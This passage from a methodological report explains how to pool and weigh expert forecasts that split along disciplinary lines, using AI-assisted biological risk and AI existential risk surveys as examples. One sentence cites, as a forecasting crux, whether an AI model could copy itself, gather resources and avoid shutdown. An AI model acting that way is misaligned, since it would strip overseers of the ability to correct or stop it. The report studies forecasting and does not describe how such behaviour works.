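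Once every pair has finished, organisers could circulate all six written accounts and then ask for revised estimates, which should come from individuals rather than pairs. *The Cost of Collaboration* found that pairs gave outside estimates less weight than people working alone did, because working together had made them more confident. The pairs were no better than individuals at judging how accurate their own estimates were compared with other people's.

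The records would also allow a first test of the method with almost no extra work. For questions that researchers can soon answer, such as how often a new model corrects a faulty cloning plan, organisers can compare each pair's joint figure with the midpoint of its two private ones. If the joint figures are no closer to the truth over a few dozen questions, averaging the private figures would have been at least as accurate as having the pairs confer.

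## Combining estimates when disagreement follows disciplinary lines

Pairs and panels usually produce several estimates, while a risk model normally takes one number for each node. An average is a reasonable summary if the estimates are scattered at random, but it may not be if they cluster by field, as the forecasts in the 2025 trial did. Organisers should find out why the fields differ before averaging their estimates.

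### Finding the source of a split

A gap between fields may only reflect who happened to take part. To check, organisers can shuffle the field labels among the respondents thousands of times and count how often the shuffled groups show a gap as large as the real one. In the trial survey, even the clearest gap, between virologists and everyone else, could have been due to chance.

Field may also be the wrong way to group experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts who fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with concepts from AI safety research. Unfamiliarity may not be the cause of their lower concern, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Either way, grouping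 the respondents only by profession would have hidden the split, so it helps to record what each expert has read and worked on.

If the split looks real, the next step is to find out what the experts disagree about. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI debates on a popular podcast, classifies the speakers' premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral. For a cross-domain node, the first three correspond to what the question means, what the AI can do, and what follows from that capability. Moral premises shouldn't affect a probability, although they can affect which outcomes people count as harm.

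Differences in meaning are the easiest source of disagreement to check. *This Is What We Don't Know*, an article on risk assessment, warns that ambiguous terms can be a primary source of uncertainty in expert judgement. The short cases that expose false agreement within a pair also work for whole fields. Organisers can separate the other two sources by asking everyone to estimate both parts of the split node, including the part outside their own field. In this invented example, the fields disagree about how many novices would succeed with next year's models.

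| | Machine learning experts | Virologists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that models can coach beginners | 60% | 50% |
| Success if they can | 40% | 10% |
| Success if they can't | 5% | 5% |
| Overall | 26% | 7.5% |

The machine learning experts' estimate would fall from 26% to 22.5% if they adopted the virologists' view of AI progress, but to 8% if they adopted the virologists' success rates. The dispute is almost entirely about how much a capable model would help a beginner, so another briefing on AI progress would not settle it.

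The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach on a larger scale. According to its summary, the respondents included 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts and 38 superforecasters. They forecast the American economy overall and under scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and gave a probability for each scenario.

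Economists and AI experts gave moderate or rapid AI progress almost the same average probability, 61% and 62%. But when told to assume rapid progress, the median economist forecast economic growth of 3.5% a year in 2050, while the median AI expert forecast 5.3%.

Karger and colleagues also split the variance of the economists' forecasts into parts to measure where the economists disagreed. For growth in 2030, disagreement about the outcome within a scenario made up 16.1% of the variance, and disagreement about which scenario would happen made up only 0.3%. The rest was each economist's own uncertainty. This result contradicts Cunningham's 2025 analysis, which traced the dispute mainly to the pace of AI progress.

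The contrast is probably somewhat overstated. Two economists could imagine different AI systems under the label "rapid", and the calculation would count the difference as a disagreement about economics. It also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts a dispute over which of those two is likelier as a disagreement about economics too. That dispute accounts for about 2% of the variance, according to a rough estimate from the published quartiles, which would not change the conclusion. Karger and colleagues also had to leave out 11% to 21% of the economists' forecasts, depending on the question, because the economists' overall figures were incompatible with their figures for the scenarios.

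### Two pooling formulas

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one by a formula. The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities themselves:

P = Σ wᵢ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is person i's probability, wᵢ is that person's weight, and the weights sum to 1. The log-odds pool averages the log-odds instead and then converts the result back into a probability:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = Σ wᵢ ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

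The forecasts for the trial's model group can serve as an example. It treats each group's median as every member's answer, and leaves out the biosecurity experts, whose median lay between the other two. That gives 30 superforecasters at 16% and 17 virologists at 40%. If every person has equal weight, the linear pool is

(30 × 16% + 17 × 40%) / 47 = 24.7%.

If each field has half the weight, the average estimate is (16% + 40%) / 2 = 28%. Averaging the log-odds of the two estimates (−1.66 and −0.41) with the same weights gives −1.03, which converts back to 26.3%.

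| | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each person | 24.7% | 23.1% |
| Equal weight for each field | 28.0% | 26.3% |

All four results are far above the 5.2% of novices who succeeded. Both groups' answers were above that figure, so no weighted average of them could have reached it. Some analysts multiply the pooled log-odds by a factor above 1, which can take the result outside the experts' range. Reaching 5.2% from 26.3% would have required a factor of 2.8, and nobody had a reason to choose that number beforehand.

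The two formulas give similar results here but can differ greatly for rare events. If experts in one field estimate 0.1% and experts in the other estimate 10%, with equal weights, the linear pool is about 5% and the log-odds pool about 1%. The linear pool suits a dispute between two rival accounts when one is right and nobody knows which. The log-odds pool makes more sense when all the experts are making the same judgement with some random error, since it keeps one high answer from dominating the result. But an answer close to zero can dominate it, and a single answer of exactly 0% makes the pooled estimate zero.

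The log-odds pool is also awkward to use with sequential conditioning, because the pooled probabilities of the capability levels may not sum to 1. In the earlier example, half of an invented machine learning panel gave three capability levels probabilities of 0.65, 0.30 and 0.05, and the other half gave 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25. The linear pool gives 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15, which sum to 1. Pooling each level's log-odds separately gives 0.50, 0.35 and 0.12, which sum to 0.97 and have to be rescaled.

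### Weighting people or fields

Giving each person equal weight is fair if their errors are unrelated. But if virologists make the same mistakes because they had the same training, surveying more of them adds little information. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* identifies this dependence as one of the main obstacles to combining judgements. Under the earlier formula for correlated errors, with a correlation of 0.3 within each field, the 30 superforecasters are equivalent to 3.1 independent people and the 17 virologists to 2.9. Weighting the groups in that proportion gives a linear pool of 27.7%, almost the same as giving each field equal weight.

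One problem with weighting fields equally is that the result depends on how the fields are defined. With machine learning as the other field, domain experts get two thirds of the weight if virologists and biosecurity experts count as two fields, but half if they count as one. Equal weighting also gives a field with one representative as much weight as a field with thirty. Organisers should fix the fields and weights before they see any estimates, because afterwards they may be tempted to choose the ones that give the answer they expected.

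A hierarchical model is a compromise between the two schemes. It treats each person's log-odds as the sum of an overall centre, an effect shared by everyone in their field, and a personal deviation. If the field effects are zero, the centre is the pool by person, and as they grow it approaches the pool by field. If field effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 and personal deviations 1.5, and each group's median is used as its average, the centre is 25.3%. The model also lowers the virologists' figure from 40% to 35% and raises the superforecasters' from 16% to 18%, because part of the gap between small groups is probably due to chance.

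Data from only two or three fields provide very little information about how large field effects usually are, so the modeller largely has to assume the 0.5. The model also can't detect an error that every field shares. In this example, its 95% interval for the centre runs from 13% to 43%, which still excludes the trial's result.

Organisers can also split the question and give each field the part it knows best. Before the trial, the superforecasters' median for the web-only group was 8%, and the virologists' medians implied that models would multiply success by 1.33. Multiplying the two gives a forecast of 10.7% for success with models, which is lower than either group's own forecast and closer to the result. However, an organiser in 2025 could easily have done the opposite, reasoning that virologists know how hard laboratory work is. The virologists' 30% for the web-only group, multiplied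 by the superforecasters' factor of 2, gives 60%. Organisers therefore need evidence that a field has been accurate on the kind of question they assign to it, because a job title alone is weak evidence.

### Keeping two clusters apart

The 28% from the linear pool may be a figure that nobody believes. In the example, one group thinks about one novice in six would succeed, the other thinks two in five would, and neither has an account of the laboratory work that leads to 28%. HaDuong (2008) describes a more extreme case, in which some climate experts contradicted one another completely. Their ranges did not overlap, so a method that relies on finding the overlap fails.

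A mixture keeps both clusters. In each run of a Monte Carlo simulation, the computer picks a field, then a person from that field, and draws a value from that person's range. The results form two peaks, one near 16% and one near 40%. They have the same average as the linear pool, but the modeller can see that values between the peaks are unlikely. Karger and colleagues combined their economists' forecasts this way (without the choice of field) to preserve the disagreement. They acknowledge research showing that a mixture of well-calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated, so its percentiles need some caution.

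Analysts can also run the whole risk model once with each field's estimates and report both totals. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, points out that large differences between experts may reflect different schools of thought, and that analysts may do better to test how each school affects the result than to combine them. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models*, on medical statistics, accepts separate reporting in some cases, but notes that it can become a burden when the estimates feed a larger model with other uncertain inputs.

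The number of versions of the risk model to run depends on whether the modeller mixes answers from different fields. If two fields disagree about ten nodes, trying every combination of their answers produces 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. Keeping each field's answers together produces two versions, one for each field.

### Sampling one person's answers together

Keeping each person's answers together also prevents errors, because a person's estimate for one node often depends on their beliefs about another. Suppose a risk model multiplies the share of novices who succeed in the laboratory by the share of those who then avoid detection. A superforecaster who thinks only unusually capable people would succeed in the laboratory expects most of them to avoid detection too. A virologist who thinks many ordinary people would succeed expects more of them to be caught.

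| | Succeed in the laboratory | Then avoid detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster | 16% | 60% | 9.6% |
| Virologist | 40% | 30% | 12.0% |

The two disagree about both nodes but nearly agree about the product. A simulation that draws each node from a random person would also combine 16% with 30%, for a product of 4.8%, and 40% with 60%, for a product of 24%, although neither person holds either combination of views. This would raise the average from 10.8% to 12.6% and make the range look far wider than the real disagreement. In other cases mixing makes the range too narrow, as it did with experts' success rates across capability levels.

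Murray and colleagues avoided both errors by keeping each expert's answers together, which requires experts who have answered every question. If machine learning experts and virologists answered only the questions in their own fields, drawing one person from each field can't reproduce a link between one person's view of AI and the other's view of the laboratory.

### Whether discussion closes the gap

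Organisers would have less need for these methods if discussion brought the fields together. The most thorough attempt to do this for AI risk is an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this project, which followed up the 2022 forecasting tournament. In April and May 2023, it involved 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it would. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, while the concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI.

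Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued on a private forum, and held fortnightly video calls in which each summarised the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. These small changes had little to do with the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the response of governments and the public to AI after the release of GPT-4.

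Participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. But Rosenberg and colleagues had chosen people who disagreed strongly, and the question won't be resolved for decades. Specialists who disagree about a laboratory success rate may be easier to persuade.

The project also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the final risk. Participants and staff produced about 250 ideas. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by an expected 1.2 points, or about 5%. The expected narrowing is an average over both possible answers, weighted by the probability each participant gave them.

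The two groups also tended to have different cruxes, so evidence that settled one group's doubts would often not change the other group's views. Concerned participants would learn most from progress in making AI systems follow human intentions, while sceptics would learn most from new lethal technologies or demonstrations of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability were weak cruxes for both groups, though people often argue about them.

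Changing the question narrowed the gap more than discussion did:

| Outcome | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes one of several severe harms in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Much of their disagreement was about what would happen after that and how soon. Capability was still part of the dispute, because they differed about how long AI would take to far surpass people in every field.

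Later evidence on discussion is mixed. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their scientific opponents. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers, such as that both theories had become more precise. In the resurvey by Parry and colleagues, the forecasts that converged did so after a measured result, not just an exchange of views. Organisers who want two fields to agree should therefore look for a question that both consider important and that an experiment could soon answer.

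Where no such experiment exists, the combined estimate can depend more on the choice of formula than on anything the participants said. In the adversarial collaboration, the mean of all 22 final estimates is about 12%. The median is 2.2%, the midpoint between the highest estimate from a sceptic (2%) and the lowest from a concerned participant (2.4%).

### When a decision needs one number

Reporting two estimates leaves the official who asked for the risk to choose between them. The official may object that two numbers are not an answer, since they still have to approve or reject a safeguard, and they could simply pick whichever figure supports the decision they already prefer. Pooling the estimates into a single figure moves that choice to the modeller who sets the weights, and the official may not notice it.

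The two fields' estimates often lead to the same decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and would halve the yearly chance of an attack that does $1 billion of damage. If experts in one field put that chance at 0.3% and experts in the other put it at 0.6%, the safeguard prevents an expected $1.5 million or $3 million of damage a year, and is worth buying either way.

If the first field's figure is 0.1% instead, the safeguard prevents only $0.5 million of expected damage by that field's estimate, and the fields recommend different decisions. The official can then ask how much weight the second field needs for the safeguard to pay for itself. With a weight of w on the second field, the expected benefit in millions of dollars is

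0.5 × (1 − w) + 3 × w,

which equals the cost of 1 when w is 0.2. An official who thinks there is at least a one in five chance that the second field is right should buy the safeguard. That is easier to judge than the exact risk, and it shows how much the decision depends on the disagreement.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability is often the wrong way to describe AI risk, because most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than chance. It recommends two measures called belief and plausibility. If one side of a die definitely has a star and three others might, the belief that a star will come up is 1/6 and its plausibility is 4/6. The gap between the two figures shows how much is unknown, but an official whose threshold for acting lies between them still has to decide how to weigh them.

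Some risk models need a single number, for instance to add up the risks from many kinds of attack. The linear pool is the natural choice for these models because expected damage is proportional to probability, so averaging the fields' probabilities gives the same result as averaging their estimates of expected damage. The modeller should publish the weights and each field's total next to the pooled figure, so that an official who trusts one field more can recalculate the figure with different weights.
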